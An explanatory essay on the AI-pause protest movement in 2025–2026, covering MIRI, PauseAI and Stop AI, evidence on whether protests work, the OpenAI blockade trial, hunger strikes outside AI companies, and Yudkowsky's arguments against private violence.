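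MIRI made the campaign with Don't Panic, an advertising agency, and planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. The film got a mixed reception on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *rcc's Shortform*, the user rcc (2026) supported an emotional appeal but complained that this one made people feel bad about extinction without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. The film also doesn't define superintelligence, so viewers have to visit the website to find the argument.

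Caleb Biddulph replied that many people respond better when the emotion comes first, and that films like *The Terminator* have already made the idea familiar. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising would be better than none, because its absence suggests that few people care. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on what people already believe about AI. MIRI could test this by showing the film to people who have never heard of it.

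### Do protests work?

Some of the best evidence on whether protests work comes from studies that compare places where it unexpectedly rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry. Rain tends to keep people at home, and it falls more or less at random with respect to politics. If the two sets of places later vote differently, the likely cause is the protest and not the opinions that led people to protest. In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens (2025) reviewed five studies that use this method or a close variant, and concluded with about 90% confidence that protests work in certain contexts.

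One of the strongest studies concerns the Tea Party, a conservative movement that protested across the United States in April 2009. Where it rained on the day of the protests, the Republicans' share of the vote at a later election was about 1.6 percentage points lower. The study repeated the calculation with rainfall on 627 other dates, and rain on hardly any of them predicted the vote as well. It estimated that each additional protester brought the Republicans about 12.6 votes.

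The other studies vary in quality. Where it rained on the first Earth Day in 1970, babies born a decade later had more birth defects, possibly because weaker environmental protests led to weaker protection from pollution. A study of the 2017 Women's March found that the protests increased the vote for female candidates. But a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed a basic check, because rain a month before the protests began predicted the vote nearly as well as rain during them. Dickens left that study out of the combined estimate.

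The studies that passed give an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points for peaceful protests. Researchers often don't publish studies that find no effect, so Dickens recalculated the average as if there were one such unpublished study for every published one. The gain fell to 0.8 points and was barely statistically significant. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US and would have preferred to find that protests work, so it is reassuring that the review includes this test.

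In the study of 1960s civil rights protests, violent protests instead reduced the vote for the protesters' side by about 5.6 points among white voters. Dickens has since looked at the evidence on disruptive but nonviolent protests and found it mixed.

These results don't clearly favour either MIRI's approach or PauseAI's. At the Tea Party's rate, a rally of 1,000 people would be worth about 13,000 votes and a march of 100,000 about 1.3 million, so a hundred such rallies would gain as many votes as one such march. Arnold's argument holds only if large marches have much more effect per person and small ones have almost none. The five studies can't settle this because they all covered large, nationwide American protests.

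There are other reasons for caution. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican, but people who want an AI pause have no obvious party to vote for. A demand as unusual as a worldwide halt might also put people off where a familiar one would not. And protests that change votes may still not change policy. Social Change Lab, a research group whose earlier literature review Dickens checked, had low confidence that protests influence policy or policymakers' beliefs.

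Social Change Lab also surveyed the British public before and after major protests. In the discussion of *Protest movements*, a critic objected that people may tell a pollster what they think they're supposed to say, and that a control group doesn't correct for this if the protest itself changes what they think they should say. The researchers agreed that the surveys had limitations and said they already treated them as their weakest evidence.

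### Should AI safety be a mass movement?

Some people in AI safety worry that a mass movement would stop being about extinction, because many people who dislike AI are thinking about jobs, art or a datacentre near their home. Trazzi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who estimated that about half the participants in the July march came from groups with such concerns and thought this was "how this basically has to work". At PauseCon, one volunteer described people signing a petition as soon as they heard it was against AI, so a politician who counts those signatures as support for a treaty with China will be misled.

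PauseAI has tried to limit this risk. Local groups must accept its core documents and code of conduct, and the global body can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI says it will not ally with anyone it expects to foster violence. It also thinks people can come round to its view. At the end of the February march in London, which it organised with groups concerned about present-day harms, participants held a citizens' assembly and, by PauseAI's account, converged on the demand for a pause without prompting. The December march, which had very different demands, suggests that participants won't always converge in this way.

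Another objection is that public opinion has little influence on a decision like this, or that building a movement will take too long. PauseAI responds with an example from its February 2026 conference at the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, an MEP, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI argues that expert briefings can persuade a politician like her, but only voters can make it safe for her to act. It also thinks the organisation has to exist before a crisis, because the chance to act in one is brief. Events in London in September fit that argument quite well, since PauseAI UK was already there when tens of thousands of people suddenly wanted to join something. But a treaty also needs China, and in June PauseAI still had no organised presence anywhere in Asia.

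PauseAI US has attracted criticism of its own. The group refuses to work with AI companies, and Elmore told volunteers at PauseCon that it pushes for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". The MIRI employee noticed that the lobbying workshop instead taught polite, professional conversation, and left agreeing with the group's platform more than online arguments had led them to expect.

PauseAI US's lukewarm attitude to technical research is harder to defend. The group only "cautiously" supports some technical safety work, because it thinks AI companies can easily capture researchers who depend on them for access. Its defenders add that some so-called safety research mostly makes AI more capable, and that alignment is too far behind to catch up in time. One critic called the position "insane", arguing that individual researchers can't stop AI by staying out of the field, because plenty of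 people who see no danger will carry on. Unless governments agree on a halt, the critic said, alignment research matters most. Even a successful pause would need that research, since on PauseAI's own terms training can't resume until somebody has shown how to make AI safe.

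## Where do MIRI and the protest groups stand on lawbreaking and violence?

MIRI, PauseAI and Stop AI all reject violence by individuals. PauseAI also rules out peaceful lawbreaking, which Stop AI practises. Yudkowsky defends the use of military force by states as a last resort to enforce a treaty, a subject the protest groups mostly don't discuss.

Arguments about the movement often mix up lawful protest, nonviolent lawbreaking, unlawful violence and the force that states might use to uphold a treaty. Whether an act is legal doesn't determine how much harm it does. Chaining a door shut is a crime that usually injures nobody, while an airstrike on a datacentre could be legal and kill people.

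| | Lawful protest | Nonviolent lawbreaking | Unlawful violence | State force under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Supports it, but will hold its own march only with 100,000 pledges | Yudkowsky's essay on violence doesn't discuss it | Yudkowsky rejects it | Accepts it if diplomacy fails |
| PauseAI | Its main method | Rules it out | Condemns it | Wants a treaty, but doesn't explain how states would enforce it |
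| Stop AI | Uses it | Its main method | Rejects it | Wants governments to impose a ban, and relies on peaceful pressure abroad |

### Stop AI's blockade and the trial

Stop AI writes on its website, in a passage UnHerd quotes, that nonviolent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate. Its co-founder Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller with a degree in physics and maths, had tried similar methods for other causes. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. According to Techdirt, he moved to the Bay Area around 2024 to organise civil disobedience against AGI.

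On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* gives the prosecution's account. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. The group wanted to break the law openly and accept the consequences.

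Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime if it prevents a more serious harm. The defence had also subpoenaed Altman to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena. A necessity defence generally fails if the defendant had a legal alternative, and PauseAI's marches are an obvious one.

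In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespass, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026). She faced up to a year in jail and was sentenced to 14 days minus time served, which Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) puts at about a week.

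The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, found it absurd that a 69-year-old woman should go to jail while the heads of AI companies did not. Holdo (2026) quotes both in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* and defends Kaufmyn, who said she had wanted to "sound the alarm".

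By that measure, jail helped her. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet at the press conference that about 20 Stop AI members held before the trial. After the sentence, news sites as far away as Israel covered the case, and Democracy Now! broadcast Kaufmyn speaking from the county jail. The programme then interviewed Connor Leahy of ControlAI, so the blockade also got a lobbying group on air.

### The hunger strikes

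A hunger strike on a public pavement is usually legal, but the striker risks serious harm. In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

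Michaël Trazzi, who now leads Stop the AI Race, fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* describes his protest as inspired by Reichstadter's, and The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that three men took part across San Francisco and London. The strike may have helped put the idea of a conditional pause to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, but there is no evidence that it persuaded him.

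Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. The main demand was that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, reports that Callender also asked Anthropic to stop training AI and to spend at least 80% of its "cash and revenue" on lobbying for a treaty. Anthropic was unlikely to agree to that, but TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that meeting any one of eight conditions would end the strike. It also describes a demand for a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which would cost the company far less.

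Callender hoped to put pressure on Anthropic through its reputation, saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if the fast had to last 40 days or more (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*).

Effective altruists disagreed about hunger strikes. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter reported the post to the moderators and argued that a fast mostly reaches people who already agree and encourages others to harm themselves for the same attention. Another thought that effective altruists were too quick to call hunger strikes useless when they had little evidence either way. The worry about imitation seems reasonable, since Trazzi followed Reichstadter's example.

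In his main statement on violence, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky doesn't mention hunger strikes or blockades, or respond to Stop AI, which has criticised him publicly. This leaves MIRI's view of civil disobedience unclear. He argues that stopping one company would not stop AI, which implies that locking a company's doors for an afternoon would not either. But Kaufmyn and Callender were mainly trying to send a message, and his argument has little bearing on whether protests like theirs do that effectively.

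### Two incidents

In November 2025 Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, its other founder. One of the group's leaders alleged that Kirchner had punched him in a dispute about the organisation. Kirchner disappeared within days. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the police and the company, which locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed. The police warning that he might be violent does not show that he planned anything. He was still missing in July 2026. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

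Stop AI reported a founder to the police and to the company it was campaigning against, which is strong evidence that it meant what it said about nonviolence. It also shows that people inside the group thought the founder might be dangerous.

On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a suspect, whom some commentators called a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI condemned the attack and rejected that description in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence*. It said the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to PauseAI, none explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. It also said he had no role in the group, had attended none of its events and had received no support from it.

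PauseAI has an obvious interest in distancing itself from the suspect. But it also disclosed that after the attack a moderator began deleting the suspect's messages as part of banning him, and stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. A group trying only to protect its image would probably have left that out.

PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them desperate people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. The suspect's case fits this argument poorly, since he had access to PauseAI's server for two years. But he posted only about once every three weeks, so he may have been isolated in the way PauseAI describes.

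### Yudkowsky's case against violence

Yudkowsky responded to the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, arguing that force by a well-run state differs from other violence because people can learn the rules and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police won't come for them over unpaid tax. The law may be unjust, and a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, but people can't plan their lives around unknown attackers. He wants the force behind a ban on superintelligence to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

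Yudkowsky's main argument against unlawful violence is that, like a halt at a single company, it would not stop AI. If Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. No single researcher is essential to superintelligence either, because somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. Closing a coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of humanity. Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which fails however certain the diagnosis is.

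He also thinks violence turns the public and politicians against a movement. Some supporters of faster AI development have taunted members of the movement to halt AI for not being violent, and he tells young readers that the taunts are a sign that these supporters expect to benefit from violence.

The claim that violence achieves nothing is too strong, because even a short delay could be useful, as with a halt in one country. One commenter pointed out that closing a leading lab might delay AI development by months. Another suggested the more defensible claim that violence has worse expected results than peaceful methods. Any delay would probably be short, while the damage to the campaign for a treaty could last for years.

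The puppies are also a poor comparison because they have nothing to do with cancer, whereas the head of an AI company contributes to the danger Yudkowsky fears. Someone considering an attack may hope to frighten other executives into stopping. Yudkowsky's point about replacement is a better answer to that person, because an executive who resigns in fear will have a successor.

He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. A commenter who had reviewed the research put the chance that violent protests don't work at 80%, and the chance that they backfire at 40%. The commenter found no good direct evidence on mostly peaceful movements with occasional violence, which is the case that matters here.

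Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky argued against terrorism on the grounds that it doesn't work. If terrorism is wrong only because it fails, a person who expects it to succeed has no reason to refrain. When people on Twitter drew that conclusion, he replied that he hadn't said it and linked to an essay called *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He had focused on futility in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* because he thought that argument would convince even people who doubted his side's morals. That is sensible when addressing opponents, but a potential attacker also needs to hear the moral case.

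### The airstrike sentence

Critics often quote Yudkowsky as calling for "bombing datacenters", or even "nuking" them. He says both quotations are fabricated. He thought the wording of his Time op-ed, which the magazine gave him one day to write, plainly excluded "some guy with a truck bomb".

He gives two reasons for mentioning force so openly. A treaty does little if nobody will enforce it, and wars can start when one government misjudges what another will do. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored datacentre, he would want the United States and China to make clear that they were frightened enough to destroy it with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

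An airstrike is a kind of bombing, so the disputed phrase is accurate enough, but it leaves out who would carry out the strike and under what conditions. Without those details, a reader could take it as advice to individuals. As for the "nuking" version, a commenter found a 2023 podcast in which Yudkowsky imagined a treaty committing the United States and China to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of chips. Yudkowsky later retracted the remark, as the commenter acknowledged.

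The policy is still risky when quoted correctly. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because doing so would end badly for North Korea, but he is guessing how a secretive government would behave under attack.

Some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers have blurred the same distinction. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* compares blockades, sit-ins and hacktivism to what he suggested, but they have little in common. He was asking governments to enforce a law, while activists usually turn to blockades because governments haven't made one.

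### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

The philosopher Émile Torres, a longtime critic of the movement, and others argue that claims of certain extinction invite violence. Someone who believes a few companies are about to kill their family may see an attack as self-defence. Before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was urging nonviolent action, but most people think force is justified against someone holding a gun to their head.

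Yudkowsky replies that a claim doesn't become false because somebody might use it to justify violence. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 built a coalition and, eventually, a system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines. He accepts that leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, and says they do. But they can't control everyone, and he thinks it would be foolish to limit what society may discuss because of how one disturbed person might react.

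Yudkowsky is right that the risk of violence has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The critics have a better argument about how people word the warning. A speaker can say that AI might kill everyone, and that this is reason enough to stop, without claiming that it certainly will. But if Yudkowsky is as confident as he sounds, softening his words would mislead his audience. Whether he should speak this way therefore depends partly on whether his confidence is justified, which readers of the op-ed disagreed about in 2023.

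His prediction has moved some people toward lawbreaking. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* begins with his statement that everyone will probably die, then proposes direct action, including civil disobedience. Such action is still far from violence, and Stop AI's treatment of Kirchner suggests that people who break the law peacefully can take the difference seriously.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act", given how much money technology companies can spend on lobbying. Another answered that on Yudkowsky's view the result would be extinction. A third replied that private violence would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which would each protect AI development at home, and that winning a legislative vote is much easier. This is a convincing argument about tactics, but it doesn't explain why private force would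 be wrong if the odds were better.

Other commenters questioned whether force is legitimate just because a state uses it. One cited Parliament's war against Charles I, arguing that Parliament's claim rested on the rules the king had broken. A reader in Russia wrote that laws there are so broad that everyone breaks one, so nobody can reliably avoid punishment. Yudkowsky limits his account of predictable force to well-run states, but his treaty would have to work in Russia too. The treaty would be easier to obey than the laws the reader described, because people don't build giant datacentres unintentionally.

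### The debate in December 2026

More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers were among them. Stop AI was prominent at the protest, but few people were arrested. By mid-afternoon, when most of the crowd had left, police had arrested at least four people for blocking the front doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) names Reichstadter as one of them.

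Two weeks later Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI safety advocates and how willing they are to take drastic measures. UnHerd had offered one explanation in February, that people in the field had traditionally worked with companies and governments from the inside and worried that they wouldn't be taken seriously. Yudkowsky's argument suggests another explanation, that if only a worldwide agreement can help, fear alone is no reason to choose tactics that don't bring that agreement closer.

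Supporters of civil disobedience can answer that Kaufmyn's week in jail brought the danger to the attention of people who would never read a draft treaty. It is harder to tell whether it also made them more willing to support a treaty, and research on disruptive but peaceful protest has found mixed results. When Pho's article appeared on 2 December, Callender was on the tenth day of the hunger strike.
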